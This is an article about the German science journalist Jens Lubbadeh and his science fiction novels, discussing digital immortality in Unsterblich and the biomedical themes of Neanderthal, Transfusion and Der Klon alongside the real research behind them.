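# Jens Lubbadeh: German science journalist and science fiction novelist

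## Who is Jens Lubbadeh, and how did he come to write novels?

Jens Lubbadeh is a German science journalist who also writes science fiction thrillers. Heyne, a Munich publisher in the Penguin Random House group with a long science fiction list, has published four of them: *Unsterblich* ("Immortal", 2016), *Neanderthal* (2017), *Transfusion* (2019) and *Der Klon* ("The Clone", 2022). In the first, a company sells digital copies of the dead. The other three draw on biology and medicine.

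Lubbadeh reportedly studied biology and then trained as a journalist. He is also reported to have worked as a freelancer and as an editor at Spiegel Online, the news website of the weekly *Der Spiegel*, and at the German edition of Technology Review. Technology Review was founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1899 and covers new technologies and their commercial, social and political effects, according to its mission statement, *Our mission*.

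### From reporting to fiction

Lubbadeh doesn't explain his move to fiction at the front of his first novel, *Unsterblich* (2016), which has no foreword and goes straight from three lines of Queen's "Who Wants to Live Forever" to the prologue. But what he brought from journalism is easy to see in the novels.

In the second chapter of *Neanderthal* (2017), a researcher named Max Stiller examines a Neanderthal leg bone, some 50,000 years old, under a microscope. Three evenly spaced lines run round the top of the bone, and three more round the bottom. Stiller first rules out that the marks came from a meal, because the tooth marks of a hyena, a bear or a cannibal would look quite different and the lines are too regular for scraping. Somebody probably cut them with a stone knife. Then he tilts the bone, moves the lamp and finds a worn zigzag joining the two sets of lines, which persuades him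 that he is looking at art.

He still wants tests. A protein analysis should confirm that the bone is human. Stone residue in the grooves would identify the rock that the carver used, and with a lot of luck the grooves might also hold the carver's DNA. The DNA would help because Stiller does not know whether the carver was another Neanderthal, a modern human, or a Denisovan, a member of an extinct human group that scientists know mainly from its DNA. The novel's newly discovered cave is invented, but the bone comes from Vindija, a real site in Croatia. Bones from there supplied most of the first draft of the Neanderthal genome in 2010.

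All this fits a biology degree, but a careful novelist could have got the same material from a few papers and a long talk with a palaeoanthropologist, which is more or less how a science journalist works anyway. The amount of procedure Lubbadeh includes seems more telling. He gives the order in which his scientist would run his tests, and the man's worry about getting the results written up in English before a congress in Philadelphia, though the plot only needs a scientist who knows Neanderthal bones. Lubbadeh takes the same trouble over Stiller's deafness, describing the signs for "hungry", "sorry" and "pizza" movement by movement and noting when a colleague switches from German to American sign language.

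Some of his storytelling devices also come from journalism. Early in *Unsterblich*, the main character, Benjamin Kari, picks up a copy of *The New York Times* on his way to a meeting. The reader learns about the world of 2044 from its headlines, which report disarmament talks between China and the United States, a climate conference in Reykjavik that has ended without a breakthrough, and the takeover of what remains of Microsoft. In *Neanderthal* he goes further and builds whole chapters out of documents. The table of contents lists several private letters, a letter to the Federal Chancellor and an extract from the transcript of a talk show called "Gesunde Einstellung" ("Healthy Attitude").

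### The books and their editions

The first novel went on sale on 11 July 2016, according to the online catalogue Author Wars, whose entry draws on the publisher's website and places the book in Heyne's August 2016 programme. The imprint page of the first edition reads "01/2016", but January cannot be right, because the typeset pages carry a production stamp of 13 June 2016. The book was a large-format paperback of 448 pages and cost €14.99. The same imprint page labels it a "Deutsche Erstausgabe", or first German edition, a term that German publishers normally keep for translations, but names no translator. The imprint of *Neanderthal* has the usual wording for a book written in German, "Originalausgabe".

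Heyne published *Das Neanderthal-Projekt*, a free e-book, on 16 October 2017 according to Author Wars, exactly four weeks before Lubbadeh's second novel. Each cover uses an 1859 lithograph by Johann Carl Fuhlrott, the schoolteacher who recognised the bones from the Neander valley as those of an ancient human. The covers and the timing suggest that Heyne meant the e-book as a taster for the novel.

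*Neanderthal* followed on 13 November 2017, according to both Author Wars and the retailer Galaxus. The "12/2017" on its imprint page is the month of the publisher's programme. The novel is a police story, and at 528 pages it is longer than his first. A detective in a health-obsessed future Germany finds what look like Neanderthals in a mass grave only thirty years old. *Transfusion* came out in November 2019.

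Heyne published Lubbadeh twice in 2022. On 10 January it reissued his debut as a cheaper paperback, at €9.99, with a new cover and an added subtitle, "Sie werden dich beherrschen" ("They will rule you"). The opening pages are the same in both editions, down to the page breaks. The subtitle turns a one-word title about not dying into a threat, but it is better evidence of how Heyne wanted to sell the book than of what Lubbadeh thinks about digital immortality.

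His other book that year was *Der Klon*, published as a 480-page paperback and an e-book. Author Wars, relying here on the German National Library and the book-trade database Buchhandel.de, gives the year but not the month.

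## What does Unsterblich imagine, and what does it say about digital immortality?

*Unsterblich* is set in the summer of 2044, when a company called Immortal has been selling life after death for years. It sells Eternals ("Ewige"), digital copies of dead people that appear and act among the living. John F. Kennedy is President of the United States and is negotiating disarmament with China's Deng Xiaoping. The Beatles have a new single out. In Germany, Helmut Schmidt is about to beat Helmut Kohl, which would bring his time as chancellor to 28 years, including those he served while alive. Lubbadeh also makes Eternals of people who were still living when the book came out, such as Mick Jagger and Meryl Streep.

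Benjamin Kari certifies Eternals for a firm called Fidelity, checking that each one matches the dead person and meets Immortal's standards. He loves old films and has certified Marilyn Monroe, Audrey Hepburn and many other Hollywood stars. At a meeting with Fidelity's whole board, he learns that the Eternal of Marlene Dietrich has disappeared. She had been at a Berlin restaurant with the director Lars von Trier, who wanted to make a film with her. She left for home shortly before midnight but never arrived. Immortal can normally locate any Eternal at any time, but it has lost her signal.

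Nobody at the table knows why Dietrich's Eternal has vanished. Robert Dabney, who runs Fidelity, thinks it could be the first kidnapping of an Eternal. One director suggests a virus. Another, Jessica Huber, asks whether the Thanatiker, a movement opposed to immortalisation, have murdered Dietrich. Dabney dismisses that as speculation, and she replies that his kidnapping theory is too. Fidelity has good reason to panic either way, because Paramount, which owns Dietrich's Eternal, provides a large part of its revenue together with Fox and Sony, and if a superstar can vanish, no Eternal is safe. Dabney expects to learn nothing from Immortal, so he sends Kari, who protests that he isn't a detective. Kari flies to Hamburg to question von Trier and plans to go on to Dietrich's house in Berlin.

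WDR 1LIVE, a German public radio station for young listeners, found Lubbadeh's thriller exciting and frightening and recommended it. Heyne uses that line to advertise the book, so the line is weak evidence of what critics in general thought of it.

### How Immortal makes an Eternal

The best data for a simulation comes from a life tracker, which looks like a tiny diamond at the wrist. It records the wearer's voice and way of speaking, movements, habits, heartbeat, skin conductance (a measure of sweating), and release of hormones and neurotransmitters. Lubbadeh's narrator says this captures everything a person has done, said and felt, though feelings can only be inferred from the body's signals. More than 95 per cent of Americans wear one. Immortal can generate a simulation automatically from these records. Its algorithms use the person's past behaviour to calculate how he or she would react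 to new situations, and the Eternal is as clever, witty and inventive, or as dull, as the original person was.

The stars of the twentieth century wore no trackers, so Immortal has to reconstruct them. Its data specialists check how much film and sound survives and how good it is. They look for letters, diaries and biographical documents, and for relatives or acquaintances who can describe the person. The more they find, the more complex the code. Such an Eternal is still less complete than one made from tracker data, and the narrator admits that some of the person's complexity is inevitably lost. Immortal accepts this because people mostly want the public figure.

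Someone also has to choose an Eternal's age, since Eternals never get older. For a celebrity, it is usually the age the public remembers best. Marlon Brando is a hard case because people remember both the young rebel of *On the Waterfront* and the old mafia boss of *The Godfather*. Paramount picked 36 for Dietrich. The real Dietrich had a difficult time at that age, when Hollywood was writing her off as box-office poison, but Kari considers it a good choice for an actress. The age evidently applies to her looks but not her memory, since the Eternal can talk about *Just a Gigolo*, which Dietrich made in her seventies.

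Immortal edits the memory separately. It updates Dietrich's so that she can find her way in the present and knows, for example, who Quentin Tarantino is. It also blocks Eternals from thinking about their own deaths and removes everything connected with the death of the original. Dietrich therefore loses her last fourteen years, when she shut herself in her Paris apartment, received no visitors and spoke to the outside world only by telephone. According to a psychological report, she was very probably suffering from severe depression.

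The Eternals are code and have no bodies, so Immortal lets people meet them through the NeurImplant, a brain chip that adds digital sights, sounds and other sensations to what a person perceives. The law requires the implant, which children usually receive at the age of three, and 99.9 per cent of Americans have one. To fit digital figures into real streets and rooms, Immortal digitises the whole physical world in real time, using trillions of microscopic drones that move constantly and scan the surface of the Earth. It adds the Eternals to this data, along with avatars, the doubles through which living people go to meetings or visit the Moon. Immortal calls the result Blended Reality. An Eternal in it looks as real as anyone else, but it can't touch people or be touched by them, and ordinary cameras don't pick it up.

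Lubbadeh dates the technology to 2017, the year after his book came out, when Immortal was a small start-up and the first good virtual reality headsets had just reached the shops. The headsets cut their wearers off from the real world. The implant solves that problem, but it also means that a single company supplies part of what almost everybody sees. Nobody may legally opt out, and the characters hardly seem to notice this arrangement any more.

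### Dietrich's certification

Kari met Dietrich's Eternal in 2036, eight years before she disappeared. On the flight to Hamburg he recalls the interviews, and Lubbadeh alternates between her answers and explanations of how the business works.

Kari watches for micro-expressions, which cross a face involuntarily for a fraction of a second before the person has it under control. Special cameras measure them, but after countless certifications he can see them with the naked eye. He starts with harmless questions. Dietrich says that she likes the United States very much and praises the Americans' dry humour, and her face reveals nothing. She answers throughout like a gracious star giving an interview, but later questions provoke less gracious micro-expressions. When he asks whether she would like to work with Tarantino, she shows 45 milliseconds of contempt before saying she doubts that she would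 suit his approach. When he asks whether she was ever homesick, she shows 40 milliseconds of sadness before saying no. When he asks if she feels like a traitor to her country, she shows 35 milliseconds of anger.

Then he asks how she gets on with her sister. Surprise and fear cross her face for 30 milliseconds each, and she says she has no sister. When he asks again, the fear lasts 50 milliseconds.

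Dietrich had a sister, Elisabeth, who ran a canteen and a cinema for SS men beside the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp. After the war Dietrich denied that Elisabeth existed, probably because she feared for her own career, although she helped Elisabeth rebuild her life. Kari brings up a 1906 photograph of both girls with their parents. Dietrich glances at it, shows anger for 50 milliseconds, and says that she is not the child on the right. Kari asks whether the child on the left is Elisabeth. Dietrich shows anger for another 50 milliseconds and says no.

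Kari asks her the question repeatedly over several days, and her reaction stays exactly as strong, which a living person's would not. The narrator explains that each time someone recalls an event, the brain links the memory to an emotion afresh, so a distressing memory recalled in calm surroundings loses some of its force. It can also gain force if the surroundings are upsetting. The idea comes from real memory research, where it is called reconsolidation, though no psychologist could read it off a face as neatly as Kari does. Even his own figures are not entirely consistent, since Dietrich's fear grows from 30 to 50 milliseconds between one question about her sister and the next. The rule may still hold, because Kari has changed his wording and she has just told a lie, but the difference shows how hard it would be to repeat a question under the same conditions.

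When Kari measures fine, fitting micro-expressions, he concludes that an Eternal is genuine, because no hacker has ever managed to reproduce such subtlety. If their strength stays constant over several days, he concludes that he is dealing with an Eternal and not a living person. Nobody thinks Dietrich is alive, so in her case the constancy only confirms that she works as an Eternal should.

Fidelity's psychologists jokingly named the test "Voight-Kampff" after the one in the film *Blade Runner*, where investigators ask upsetting questions, measure physical responses, and identify artificial humans by their lack of involuntary reactions. Lubbadeh's artificial Dietrich does have these reactions, so she passes, and what the film treats as proof of being human becomes a mark of a product's quality.

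The mark has been wrong at least once. Years earlier, some Saudi sheikhs paid millions of dollars for private concerts by Mick Jagger's Eternal, which Fidelity had examined and declared genuine. It was a hacker's copy, discovered because one of the sheikhs in the audience thought it was behaving and talking very oddly. Fidelity paid a large penalty, Immortal deleted the copy, and the public never heard about the incident. Kari believes Fidelity's methods have improved since, partly thanks to him.

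Last, he tests the block. He reminds Dietrich that she locked herself in her Paris apartment until she died, and tells her that this isn't normal. She shows no micro-expression and asks what he is talking about, since she is very much alive.

### Who owns the copy, and who pays for it

When a private person dies, the survivors usually commission the Eternal. For public figures, companies and studios also have a say, and if there are no survivors, the rights pass to former employers. These can be a record label or museum for an artist, and a party or even a country for a politician.

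Dietrich's grandsons auctioned the rights to her, and Paramount, her old studio, won with 15 billion dollars. Monroe cost about 22 billion, and Facebook paid 38 billion for Elvis Presley. Lubbadeh's commercial explanation for these absurd-sounding sums is that Eternals don't age. Dietrich's Eternal is worth far more than many living film stars, and Paramount has made its money back. She has made the most successful James Bond film of all time, in which she and Sean Connery fight Klaus Kinski, and has worked with Stanley Kubrick.

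An owner can also ask for changes to an Eternal. One file on Kari's desk concerns a car-industry manager who cheated on his wife for decades. She and the children don't know, and Immortal treats tracker data as strictly confidential. But the man left the rights in his Eternal to his company, so the company now knows. It wants Immortal to leave out the infidelity and expects Kari to overlook the gap when he certifies the result. This contradicts everything Fidelity stands for, but the company is a subsidiary of Immortal, and Fidelity can hardly risk arguing with Immortal. Kari dislikes such retouching but admits that it happens.

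The manager's Eternal will therefore lose a true fact that embarrasses his employer, while Dietrich's Eternal keeps a lie that protected her career. The lie is at least authentic, since the real Dietrich told it. But Kari's signature is supposed to certify both Eternals as authentic, and the word means little if it covers both. Lubbadeh describes the manager's file, Kennedy's presidency and the ownership of politicians several pages apart, without connecting them. A reader who does connect them will wonder who is allowed to alter Kennedy's Eternal.

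Ercan Yilmaz, the taxi driver who takes Kari to his hotel in Hamburg, is at the other end of the market. He has bad teeth and looks as if he hasn't slept enough for years. He could never afford immortalisation at the normal price, so he has signed up for Immortal's Eternal Life package. He says he is doing it for his children. Until he dies, he must give Immortal everything he earns beyond the cost of rent, food, his children's upkeep and other basics. In return he gets a tracker and a guaranteed Eternal. Immortal may use his data for research and sell it to marketing firms, and pages of small print give the company further rights that nobody quite understands.

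The contract is the most believable part of the book's economics, more so than the billions, because it needs no new technology, only a customer who is frightened of death and a company that can wait for its money. Dietrich's heirs received a fortune for her Eternal, but Yilmaz pays for his own with every spare euro he will ever earn, which leaves less for his children.

People objected when Immortal first offered immortalisation. They worried about their data, and they disliked the idea that a computer could calculate them completely, which seemed to leave no room for free will. The narrator raises the question of free will but does not pursue it. The free will objection is weaker than it looks, because a convincing Eternal does not prove that people are predictable. To convince the family, an Eternal only has to do things that the dead person might plausibly have done, and nobody can check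 whether the person would really have done them.

Most doubters gave in once they had seen the first Eternals, but the Thanatiker, whose name evidently comes from *thanatos*, the Greek word for death, never did. In the early chapters, readers learn about them only from what other people say. Huber, for example, calls them crazy, but she works for a firm that makes its money from Eternals.

### Does anybody survive?

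An Eternal is a behavioural replica that Immortal builds from a record of what a person said and did and from body sensor data. Mind uploading, a much more common idea in science fiction and philosophy, would instead scan a brain and reproduce its workings in a computer. Nobody could have uploaded Dietrich, because she had been dead for 44 years when Immortal made her Eternal. Everyone in 2044 has a brain chip that lets them perceive Eternals, but a tracker does the recording.

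The difference matters to someone like Yilmaz, who can't use the argument for uploading. Believers in uploading argue that a mind depends on what the brain does, so a sufficiently exact working copy would have the same mind. Plenty of philosophers disagree, and some say the copy would only be a twin. But Immortal copies only a person's words and pulse, and quite different inner lives can produce the same ones.

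The narrator says bluntly that Eternals have no consciousness, but in the next sentence he says that they take themselves for the living person. These statements contradict each other if taking oneself for somebody requires an inner life, but not if the second merely describes behaviour. When Kari asks an Eternal about its death, it answers as a living person would, and it never wonders why it can't touch anyone. On this reading, Dietrich would look angry without feeling anger.

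Kari finds this hard to keep in mind, even though his job requires it. When Dietrich suddenly gets angry, he wonders whether she is angry with him or with a memory. Huber also talks of murder rather than damage to property. Kari's test can't settle whether Dietrich is conscious. It shows that her reactions don't change over time, but a person whose memories never softened would still feel them, probably more than most people do. The narrator denies that she is conscious but gives no evidence, and he stays close to the thoughts of Kari, whose employer needs the denial to be true. If she were conscious, auctioning her, editing her and making her work for Paramount forever would look very different.

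Lubbadeh approaches the same problem through a painting. Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* hangs facing the lift on Fidelity's executive floor. On his way to the meeting, Kari stops at it and covers one half of the girl's face, then the other. One side looks sad and a little afraid, the other curious. He wonders what she really felt four hundred years ago, and reflects that the painting can't answer because it isn't an Eternal. But when he does question an Eternal about her sister, she lies to him.

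The narrator later calls Eternals frozen time, like the Vermeer. They can do anything the person could have done but can't go beyond what the person was. That is hard to reconcile with Dietrich's Eternal, which keeps up with film directors born after her best years and has spent eight years making new films. Work like that would have changed the living woman. The longer her Eternal stays the same, the less it resembles the person she would have become, yet under Kari's test that sameness counts in its favour.

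Immortal's advertising slogan is that anyone who still grieves has only themselves to blame. Lubbadeh has already answered it in the prologue. Shortly before midnight on the eve of his birthday, Kari stands in the rain outside the house of Hannah, who has been dead for six years. Her Eternal appears on the balcony in a grey cardigan slightly too big for her. He calls her name and she looks down at him, but she doesn't recognise him. Kari, who still wears a life tracker himself, goes home to his cat and a bottle of whiskey. The narrator explains only after Dietrich's certification that the block also covers Kari because he was part of Hannah's death. The scene is the strongest criticism of the product in these chapters, although an author can write such a scene and still want an Eternal of his own.

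## What do Neanderthal, Transfusion and Der Klon say about biology and medicine?

Lubbadeh sets *Neanderthal* in a Germany a few decades from now, where most people worship only their own bodies. A Ministry of Health and Happiness and the health insurers monitor how they live. Philipp Nix, a Düsseldorf police detective in his mid-forties, finds this hard to bear. He drives out to the suburbs for salami pizza, beer and the odd cigarette, and covers the smell of alcohol with garlic.

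The story begins with a man lying dead under a motorway bridge after a fifty-metre fall. He is stocky and enormously muscular, with a huge fleshy nose, thick ridges over his eyes and hardly any chin. Nix and the police doctor, Kramer, assume that he was disabled, because they can hardly think of any other reason for a body to look unusual. Readers who have seen the book's cover will recognise a Neanderthal. A heavy brow and a chinless face are among the features that distinguish Neanderthals from people today, according to the Max Planck Society's *The Neandertals*.

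### Health as a duty

Nix wears a wrist tracker, much like the characters in *Unsterblich*, but his is for his health insurer. It counts his steps and the cups of water he takes from the office dispensers. He raised his daily target to 15,000 steps to earn a bonus and now regrets it. At the end of each month, the insurer gives him penalty points for any shortfall. Too many points raise his contributions, and eventually the insurer drops him. He has so far refused an implant, although refusing also costs him money. One advantage of the wrist model is that it can't detect whether he drinks the water or pours it into a pot plant.

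Real German insurers already pay bonuses for check-ups and exercise. But the statutory insurers, which cover most Germans, base contributions on income and may not charge people more for being unhealthy. Germans call this a "Solidargemeinschaft", a community of solidarity, in which the healthy help to pay for the sick. Lubbadeh's characters still use the word, but they draw an uncomfortable conclusion from this real arrangement. They reason that since everyone pays for everyone's illnesses, each member owes it to the others not to fall ill.

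Colleagues do most of the enforcing. The police canteen serves good organic steak, but hardly anyone dares to order it. Only the old and the ill can take the lift without embarrassment, so Nix invents a sore thigh from yoga. He reflects that the ministry no longer needs to prescribe any of this because people prescribe it to themselves. His colleague Alban's scanner accidentally picks up Kramer's body mass index. Alban whispers that it is 18.6, that Kramer is underweight and that Nix must report him. The World Health Organization's usual cut-off is 18.5, so Kramer would just count as normal. Lubbadeh may have made a mistake, or the Germany of the novel may use a higher cut-off.

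### What happens to disabled people

Disabled people have almost disappeared, and those whom Nix sees are usually dead. Relatives kill some of them to restore the family's honour, and people call this an "Ehrenmord" (honour killing), a word Nix finds abominable. The usual sentence is ten years, five of them on probation, because judges accept that the situation was a burden for everyone, including the victim. Detectives make themselves unpopular whether or not they catch the killer, and a special department of the ministry, with an excellent press office, takes over such cases anyway. The insurers insist on a gene analysis of every disabled victim because newly discovered genes for disabilities are very valuable to them.

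Many German readers will think of the Nazis, who murdered disabled people in institutions and presented the killing as mercy. Lubbadeh doesn't mention the Nazis in the opening chapters, and in his version no official orders anybody's death. Instead, the state makes disability rare and shameful, and then its courts are lenient with the killers.

The narration follows Nix's point of view closely, so the remark that growing up disabled must feel like a punishment is his opinion and not necessarily Lubbadeh's. Nix had a disabled brother, Timmy, whom he disowned and who died in his early twenties. Max Stiller, the deaf Neanderthal researcher in the second chapter, would reject the remark. He considers himself a member of an oppressed cultural minority, as many deaf people do in reality, and hates being offered help. He has never heard David Bowie's "Heroes", but his phone plays it because he wants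 hearing people to notice him. He thinks most of the few remaining deaf people are far too meek.

### Editing children before birth

At the lift Nix meets two pregnant colleagues who are comparing their insurance packages. Christina's gene scan found that her daughter was at risk of autism, arteriosclerosis and an allergy, each with less than about a five per cent chance of causing illness. Even if each risk had been a full five per cent and all three were independent, the girl would have had an 86 per cent chance of avoiding all three. Christina had them all corrected. Three corrections earn a bonus edit, so she also chose red hair, and she is embarrassed to learn from Franziska that she could have chosen straight teeth instead. Franziska went to a gene architect, a specialist who assesses such edits, whom she knew from a cookery club. She hopes to get protection against baldness for her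 son at no extra cost.

Before Nix's son Marc was born, doctors found that the boy had Menkes syndrome, a real and very rare disorder in which the body can't absorb enough copper. The faulty gene is on the X chromosome. Nix's wife Elsa isn't ill because she has a working copy on her second X chromosome, but Marc has only one. The doctors expected him to die before he was three. They edited his genes in the tenth week of pregnancy, and at thirteen he is physically healthy.

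In Lubbadeh's description of the procedure, gene architects pack molecular scissors that cut DNA, together with a correct version of the gene, into harmless viruses and inject these into the mother. The viruses travel through her blood into the embryo and repair its cells. An early edit works best, because the embryo has fewer cells to repair and each repaired cell passes on the correction when it divides. A later edit needs more viruses, and too many could provoke an immune reaction in the mother. After the fifth month, the chance of success drops quickly. A late edit may still help, because for many diseases only some of the cells in the affected tissue need to be repaired.

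The gene scissors and template come from real genome editing. The viruses' route through the placenta is less convincing, because the placenta keeps out most viruses and Lubbadeh doesn't explain how these get through.

In November 2018, a year after the novel came out, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin sisters as embryos, after in vitro fertilisation, to make them immune to HIV. The Swiss daily NZZ (2022) reported that Shenzhen's university dismissed him and that a court convicted him in December 2019. He was trying to give the twins an advantage rather than cure a disease they had, so his experiment is closer to Christina's purchase than to Marc's treatment. Andrea Büchler, a law professor who chairs Switzerland's national ethics commission, told NZZ that scientists know too little about whether the gene scissors work precisely and how to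 prevent unintended effects, a concern that nobody at the lift has in the novel.

In the novel, German law forbids edits for intelligence, so some parents travel to Turkey or Eastern Europe, where clinics reportedly offer them. The law does allow edits for hair colour, so it doesn't separate treatment from improvement. A reader who wants to ban edits for red hair needs a rule that still allows the treatment Marc needs to survive. Limiting edits to a list of serious diseases may not solve the problem, because the list insurers already use includes arteriosclerosis.

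Marc is showing the first signs of what people call the Great Depression, an illness that mostly affects the young and doesn't respond to antidepressants. Doctors have also edited the genes of young people most thoroughly. Lubbadeh doesn't connect the two facts in the opening chapters, but he calls later ones "Schützende Gene" ("Protective Genes") and "Erblasten" ("Hereditary Burdens"), so it is reasonable to suspect a link. Such a link would make biological sense. One copy of the sickle-cell gene, for example, protects people against malaria, although two copies make them seriously ill. Removing every such gene as a defect would also remove the protection.

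### Where the Neanderthals come from

The dead man's phone contains no messages or contacts, only a bookmark with coordinates he typed in by hand. They mark the exact place in the Neander valley where quarry workers found the first known Neanderthal bones in 1856. According to the publisher's description at Galaxus, Nix's investigation leads him to the mass grave, which is only thirty years old. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, so either a group survived unnoticed or someone has recreated them.

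The American journalist John Darnton used a similar puzzle in an earlier but otherwise unrelated thriller, also titled *Neanderthal* (1996). In Darnton's book, a scientist disappears in the Pamir mountains after sending home a Neanderthal skull that turns out to be 25 years old, and the Goodreads description suggests that a tribe may have survived. Lubbadeh's chapter titles, which include "Projekt Neanderthal", "Die Genprime Clinic" and "Geheimprojekte" ("Secret Projects"), suggest a laboratory.

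Between the two novels, the first draft of the Neanderthal genome prompted serious discussion of whether Neanderthals could be brought back. The geneticist George Church talked about cloning one in an interview with *Der Spiegel*. The headline of Gizmodo's *Wanted* highlighted the difficulty of finding a surrogate mother by advertising for an "extremely adventurous female human" to give birth to the child. Lubbadeh reportedly worked for *Der Spiegel*'s website, but there is no evidence that he took the idea from the interview.

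Jennifer Raff, a biological anthropologist at the University of Kansas, called such an attempt "one of the most unethical things I can possibly think of". She also pointed out that nobody can simply put a Neanderthal genome into a human egg, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Resurrecting Neanderthals* (2025) reports.

In its description of *Neanderthal*, Heyne asks whether the Neanderthals were the better people. They would have little chance to show it in the novel's Germany. The policemen looking at the man under the bridge took him for disabled, although he was stronger than any of them.

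Heyne's free e-book, *Das Neanderthal-Projekt*, has almost the same title as the novel's sixteenth chapter and may be an extract from it. Author Wars lists the e-book as a "Chapter Book", not a novel.

### Young blood in *Transfusion*

Lubbadeh sets *Transfusion* (2019) in Hamburg, much closer to the present. Customs officers hoping to find counterfeit handbags X-ray a container from Mumbai and see skeletons. Five girls, all apparently aged ten or younger, have died inside during a voyage of more than seventy days. Some are still holding toy angels with the logo of Astrada, a Hamburg drug company. Astrada has become one of the most popular drug companies in the world because its drug Bimini has defeated Alzheimer's disease.

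Iliana Kornblum is Astrada's deputy head of research. Her father had Alzheimer's, and thanks to Bimini he lives on his own again. Two days after the news breaks, the chief executive, Erik Freimuth, tells her that her boss, Mark Jacobs, has resigned. Freimuth gives her Mark's job and forbids anyone to take data on Bimini out of the building. Iliana already has a copy on her laptop. She finds software there that records what she does, and bypasses it by starting the computer from a USB stick. As she looks through the files, Lubbadeh tells the story of the drug.

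Mark had spent years at Stanford comparing the blood of Alzheimer's patients with that of healthy people, hoping to detect the disease early, but had found nothing. Then he heard an old researcher mention at a conference that old mice had seemed livelier after he sewed them to young ones. Scientists had largely given up this operation, called parabiosis, in the 1970s because it was so cruel. Mark learned how to do it, cutting into the sides of old and young mice and stitching them together in pairs. Within days, each pair had grown together and shared blood. He separated them after a few weeks, and the old mice then found their way out of a maze as fast as young ones. When he killed them and sliced their brains, he saw new nerve cells, with more connections between them, in the hippocampus, where the brain forms memories.

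He then worked out what in the blood was responsible. Ordinary transfusions had the same effect, so he no longer needed to join the animals. Plasma, the liquid part of the blood, was enough on its own, and plasma from young humans also worked in old mice. Heated plasma did not work, and since heat destroys proteins, he concluded that proteins caused the effect. Blood contains more than ten thousand of them. Mark and Iliana eliminated candidates until they had a mixture of just over a hundred, called GRF6009, which became Bimini. Many of the hundred are probably superfluous, but Mark and Iliana could not remove any more without losing the effect.

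Most of this is real. Tony Wyss-Coray, a neuroscientist at Stanford, also looked for signs of Alzheimer's in blood before he became known for parabiosis. In 2014 his group reported that plasma from young mice improved the memory of old ones, and that heated plasma did not. Three years later it got similar results in old mice using plasma from human umbilical cords. Alkahest, a company he co-founded, has tested a mixture of plasma proteins on Alzheimer's patients. The mixture is called GRF6019, and Lubbadeh changed one digit of that name for the novel.

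The cure is fictional. In a first small trial, published by Stanford researchers in early 2019, patients tolerated infusions of young plasma but did no better on tests of memory and thinking. The drug's name alludes to Bimini, the island in the Bahamas where legend placed the fountain of youth. Heinrich Heine wrote a long poem about the island.

### A thousand mice

Astrada now hopes to sell Bimini for Parkinson's disease as well. Parkinson's kills nerve cells in the substantia nigra, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement, and researchers can imitate the damage in mice with poison. Iliana's team has examined a thousand mice. One group received injections of Bimini for several weeks, a control group received a placebo, and all the mice did daily movement exercises. Lubbadeh explains that without the placebo, nobody could rule out that the conditions of the experiment had changed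 how the mice moved. At the end, the team killed every animal and sliced its brain. The mice on Bimini moved much better, while the others made no further progress, and part of the substantia nigra had grown back in the treated animals.

Lubbadeh explains the control group, which few thriller writers would do. A strict reviewer would still ask whether the team assigned the mice to the groups at random, and whether the people who judged their movements knew which ones had received Bimini. Lubbadeh doesn't mention either. If the team skipped either precaution, the groups could differ for reasons unrelated to the drug. The poison also does its damage quickly, whereas patients go on losing cells for years, so a treatment that repairs mice may not help people. After what Bimini did for her father, Iliana badly needs colleagues who will doubt her. She considers the results unambiguous, yet when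 Freimuth gives her five days to present them to the supervisory board, she protests that her team hasn't evaluated masses of the data.

### Whose blood is it?

The dead girls' forearms contain shunts, small tubes that connect an artery to a vein. Doctors implant them in patients who need frequent dialysis, because a vein can't take so many needles. Andrea Parka once worked in the drug industry and now runs a campaign group against its abuses. She argues on television that traffickers sold the girls for drug trials and that the shunts were for repeated injections.

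Parka supports her case with real scandals, such as Pfizer's trial of the antibiotic Trovan during a meningitis epidemic in Nigeria in 1996. She says eleven children died in the trial, which is correct, but six of them had received the comparison drug, not Trovan. Iliana regards Parka as a skilful propagandist and sees an objection that Parka has left out. Investigators found only sedatives in the girls' bodies, and a drug trial should have left other traces.

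Neither woman considers that a shunt can also be used to take blood. Several pages later, the narrator mentions that Astrada makes Bimini from the blood of young donors. Iliana remembers that she and Mark ruled out treating patients with plasma because it would have required vast quantities of blood, but a drug made from plasma proteins needs donors too. Most readers will connect these facts, although nobody does so in the opening chapters. It is a weakness of the plot that Iliana, who helped develop the drug, doesn't see the connection at once.

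If the suspicion is right, Lubbadeh has found a harder problem than the one Parka describes. Astrada is guilty in Parka's version, but here everyone who takes Bimini would be involved too, and the drug would still work. Iliana's father would owe his memory to children like those in the container, and her daughter sleeps with an Astrada teddy bear.

### *Der Klon*

The title of Lubbadeh's fourth novel, *Der Klon*, refers to cloning, which produces a genetically identical copy of a living thing. A human clone would be almost the opposite of an Eternal in *Unsterblich*, because it would have the original person's genes but none of that person's memories.

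Buyers can easily confuse Lubbadeh's *Der Klon* with two unrelated novels of the same title, both listed by Author Wars. Heyne had already published one in 2006, by the American writer S. L. Viehl, and at 479 pages it is one page shorter than Lubbadeh's. The other, by Ronald M. Hahn, is a 2007 hardback from the publisher Zaubermond and belongs to a long-running German series of pulp novels.
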